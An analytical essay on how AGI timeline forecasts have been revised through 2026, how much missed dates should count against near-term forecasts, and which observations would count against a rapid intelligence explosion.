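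New evidence caused the next two changes. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cut the estimated doubling time of AI's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method that doesn't use time horizons. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coders twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

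The November change was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's figures to calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Simple extrapolations now put the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. When the forecasters kept only the simulations that matched the speed-up, the median date was February 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance of AGI in their sense before 2028. The research speed-up had been the scenario's worst prediction in February, but it was now five months ahead of the scenario.

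The argument stayed the same through every revision. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, restated it in a comment on the newsletter Interconnects. AI may be able to automate research engineering within a few years, and people would then need only about five more years to automate the rest of AI research, even without AI's help. With automated engineers helping them, it should take less time. Each revision changed only when this sequence starts or how much the automated engineers help. In January 2026 the group said that it still couldn't confidently predict a specific year. That is in tension with the subtitle of the November post, according to which the intelligence explosion looked likely to happen in 2027 after all.

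AGI did not stay "always 10 years away" in Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts, because both men's waits fell by far more than the time that passed. Kokotajlo's median wait fell from roughly 52 years in 2018 to ten in late 2020 and four and a half in December 2022. He then held to 2027 for two years, as Shermer would want, but during 2025 he moved the date more than three years later. By January 2026 his wait was slightly longer than it had been in December 2022, so the last part of his record does resemble Shermer's joke. Lifland's wait fell from 39 years in 2021 to six in April 2025 and was nine in January 2026.

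### How much a miss should count

Suppose a forecaster sees a 60% chance that AGI will arrive within 20 years, spread evenly at three percentage points a year, and a 40% chance that it will arrive later or never. If ten years pass without AGI, half of the 60 points are ruled out, leaving 30 for the next ten years and 40 for later or never. The chance that AGI will arrive by the 20-year deadline is then 30 out of 70, or about 43%. The same calculation gives 53% after five years and 27% after 15, and the chance reaches zero only at the deadline.

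On the same figures, the chance of AGI in the next year rises from 3% at the start to 4.3% after ten years without AGI, because the same three percentage points are a larger share of the remaining probability. The forecaster should be less confident in the near-term hypothesis but slightly more prepared for AGI next year.

A missed date counts much more heavily against a narrow forecast than a broad one. We can divide the 60% equally between a narrow version of the hypothesis, which spreads the probability of AGI's arrival evenly over five years, and a broad version, which spreads it evenly over 20.

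| Hypothesis | At the start | After 4 years without AGI |
|---|---|---|
| AGI within 5 years | 30% | 9% |
| AGI within 20 years | 30% | 34% |
| Later or never | 40% | 57% |

Four years without the event rule out 80% of the narrow version's time window but only 20% of the broad version's, so the broad version becomes slightly more probable even though their combined probability falls from 60% to 43%. Greenblatt made this kind of change in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Redwood Research, August 2025), where he halved his probability of fully automated AI research within three years but lengthened the rest of his forecast only somewhat.

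A forecaster can sometimes honestly repeat a 20-year forecast after ten years without AGI. If the original forecast gave AGI a 30% chance of arriving in years 1 to 10, 30% in years 11 to 20, 10% in years 21 to 30, and 30% later or never, then after ten years without it, the chance that it arrives within the next 20 is 40 out of 70, or 57%. That is close to the original 60%. But if a forecaster gives 60% to each new 20-year period, the chance that three in a row pass without AGI is only 0.4³, or about 6%, so three misses should make us doubt the 60%.

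In a 2013 forecast listed by AI Impacts, Fallenstein and Mennen estimated a median of about 60 years until a clear sign that human-level AI was close, because the field was then about 60 years old. In the simplest version of this rule, the median wait always equals the field's age, so each year without such a sign adds a year to the remaining wait and moves the median date two years later.

Progress in AI is also evidence, along with the passing of time. Suppose that during the ten years that passed without the predicted event, AI made advances that were three times as likely if the near-term hypothesis was true as if it was false. The odds after the miss are 3 to 4, and multiplying by three makes them 9 to 4, or 69%. Half of the window would have passed, but the forecaster would be more confident than at the start. Something similar has happened with Vinge's forecast, which looks much more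 plausible than it did in 2005 even though 22 of its 26 years have passed.

This freedom to learn from progress creates a risk of bias. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, complained that people's reactions to METR's report looked suspiciously one-sided. Probability theory offers a check: a forecaster's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by their likelihood. Suppose a forecaster starts at 40%, would rise to 80% on reading such a report, and gives the report a 4% chance of appearing. If it doesn't appear, the forecaster should fall to about 38%. One big jump towards earlier dates is therefore consistent with many small steps towards later ones, but would be hard to justify without them.

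### Broad and multi-decade forecasts

Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that AGI forecasts should spread the probability over many years, because well-informed people disagree widely and anyone with a narrow forecast has to assume that most of them are seriously wrong. Many of these people also have broad forecasts. In the distribution that Ord discusses, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050.

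Ord's own median estimate for transformative AI is 2038. By this he means AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of technological progress. His 80% interval runs from three years to 100 years. He warned that people treat a single year as a deadline, and he expected some to dismiss the whole view if 2027 passed uneventfully.

Ord's forecast is safer than a narrow one partly because it is harder to refute. Its interval runs into the 2120s, and hardly anybody now working on AI will live to see the end of it. The forecast is better suited to planning careers and institutions, which was Ord's purpose, than to serving as a test. A member of the AI Futures Project made the related point in an online discussion that if the group's dates moved later, its confidence might fall too, because the probability would spread over more years.

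Others expect a wait of decades even as their central case.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, without a deliberate slowdown | 2027 |
| Thomas Kwa, February 2026 | AI can do 99% of AI research | late 2032 |
| Toby Ord, 2026 | transformative AI | 2038 |
| Ege Erdil, 2025 | AI can do all remote work | 2045 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI better than strong professionals in every desk job | 2047 |
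| Experts, spring 2026 | the same | 2050 |

The last two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Its panel gave dates for AI that beats professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens by 2100. Differences between the milestones explain some of the spread, since an AI could do all AI research and still fail in some other occupation. But they can't explain most of it, because the AI Futures Project gives a 35% to 65% chance that an AI will match even the top experts at nearly everything before 2028. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's report, and Todd found that superforecasters had been the slowest to anticipate recent progress, but neither fact shows that the panel's dates are wrong.

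Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, based his date partly on Nvidia's revenue. He estimated that the world pays about $20 trillion a year for work that people could do remotely, roughly 200 times what buyers spent on Nvidia's AI chips in 2024. If that revenue doubled every year, it would reach $20 trillion in under eight years. Erdil expects growth to slow, as it did for Internet companies after 2000, and suggests that the growth rate might fall by 30% with each doubling. The same 200-fold rise would then take more than 30 years. The AI Futures Project assumed that AI companies' revenue would keep growing 4.1-fold a year, as it has recently, and projected that it would reach $100 trillion by the end of 2031. Both are reasonable extrapolations from a short period of rapid growth, and almost all of the disagreement is about whether that growth will slow.

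Erdil also doubts that software alone could cause an explosion, because researchers need chips for experiments and because their jobs are messier than the tasks in coding tests. He gave about a 10% chance that algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold within a decade without a large increase in chips. He expects rapid acceleration only after AI has automated much of the economy. A missed date in 2027 or 2030 would fit his view, but so would a later economic singularity.

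### Observations that would count against the hypothesis

Some events would delay a predicted outcome without showing whether the near-term hypothesis is true, while others would be evidence against the hypothesis even if they happened on schedule.

| Area | Slippage | Evidence against the near-term hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Research | companies are slow to adopt AI researchers | AI does nearly all the research, and progress is no faster |
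| Computing | a treaty or a war holds back chips for some years | chips multiply as planned, and the research still needs many people |
| Algorithms | one new model disappoints | efficiency improves more slowly as AI does more of the research |
| Other fields | a company keeps its best AI researcher for internal use | superhuman AI researchers work for years without producing expert AI in other fields |

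The November forecast applies only if nobody deliberately slows AI down, so a pause in 2027 would leave it untested. That exception is fair, but its limits need to be set in advance, or the forecast's supporters could blame any missed date on caution. A halt to large training runs would clearly qualify, but a company delaying one release while continuing its research would not.

In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that a fourfold rise in AI revenue during 2026 would point to earlier dates and a twofold rise or less to later ones. He also wanted reliable figures for how much AI speeds up coding and how much its results improve when it has longer to work on a task. This evidence would change his dates, but none of it would refute the hypothesis. He expected little evidence about takeoff within a year, and METR's report came less than eleven months later.

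The most direct test is whether automated research produces faster progress, and Tadepalli thinks the result so far is weaker than it looks. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause of Anthropic's speed-up, but it did not rule out an increase in computing power for experiments. In one model, doubling computing power for experiments relative to its trend would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast. Tadepalli also calculated that if AI made Anthropic's researchers seven times as fast, the company should prefer losing 98% of them, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues or 30% of their team's computing power to keep the latest models instead of using GPT-5.2. That implies the latest models make researchers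 about 1.3 times as fast, which would make overall progress only 10% to 12% faster.

Competition between companies also tests the hypothesis. If better internal models were already decisive, the leaders should pull away from the rest. Tadepalli points out that Google DeepMind instead caught up on public benchmarks in the autumn of 2026. One recovery is weak evidence, since DeepMind's unreleased models may still be well behind the leaders'. But it would weaken the case for a strong loop if trailing companies kept catching up while AI did more and more of the leaders' research.

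A decade without AGI would be stronger evidence against the hypothesis if chips were plentiful than if they were scarce. Money, chips and staff are growing much faster than they can for long, and in most short forecasts AI automates research before that growth slows. If growth slows first, AGI is less likely in later years than it was in earlier ones. The forecaster who spread 60% evenly over 20 years should then, after ten years without AGI, put the chance for the next ten below the 43% implied by the even spread.

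In most simulations of METR's simpler model, which Kwa built with cautious assumptions, AI software becomes between a thousand and ten million times as efficient by 2035. Even the lower end requires efficiency to slightly more than double each year on average. If it improved more slowly than that while AI did most of the research and chips kept arriving, ideas would be getting harder to find faster than AI could compensate. That would be evidence against a near-term explosion, but a 2027 without one would hardly affect Kwa's forecast.

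Tadepalli's other objection concerns the step from superhuman AI research to AI that excels at everything. People who expect a long wait often accept that AI will automate its own research, but think that progress in other fields will stall for lack of data from those fields. METR studied only AI research, so its report doesn't bear on that question. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrived in 2028 and AI still couldn't match good biologists or managers in 2038, the AI Futures Project would have been nearly right about when its milestone would arrive but wrong about what it would lead to.

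Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised but not shocked to reach the end of 2028 without something close to one. He argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when nothing decisive happens that year.
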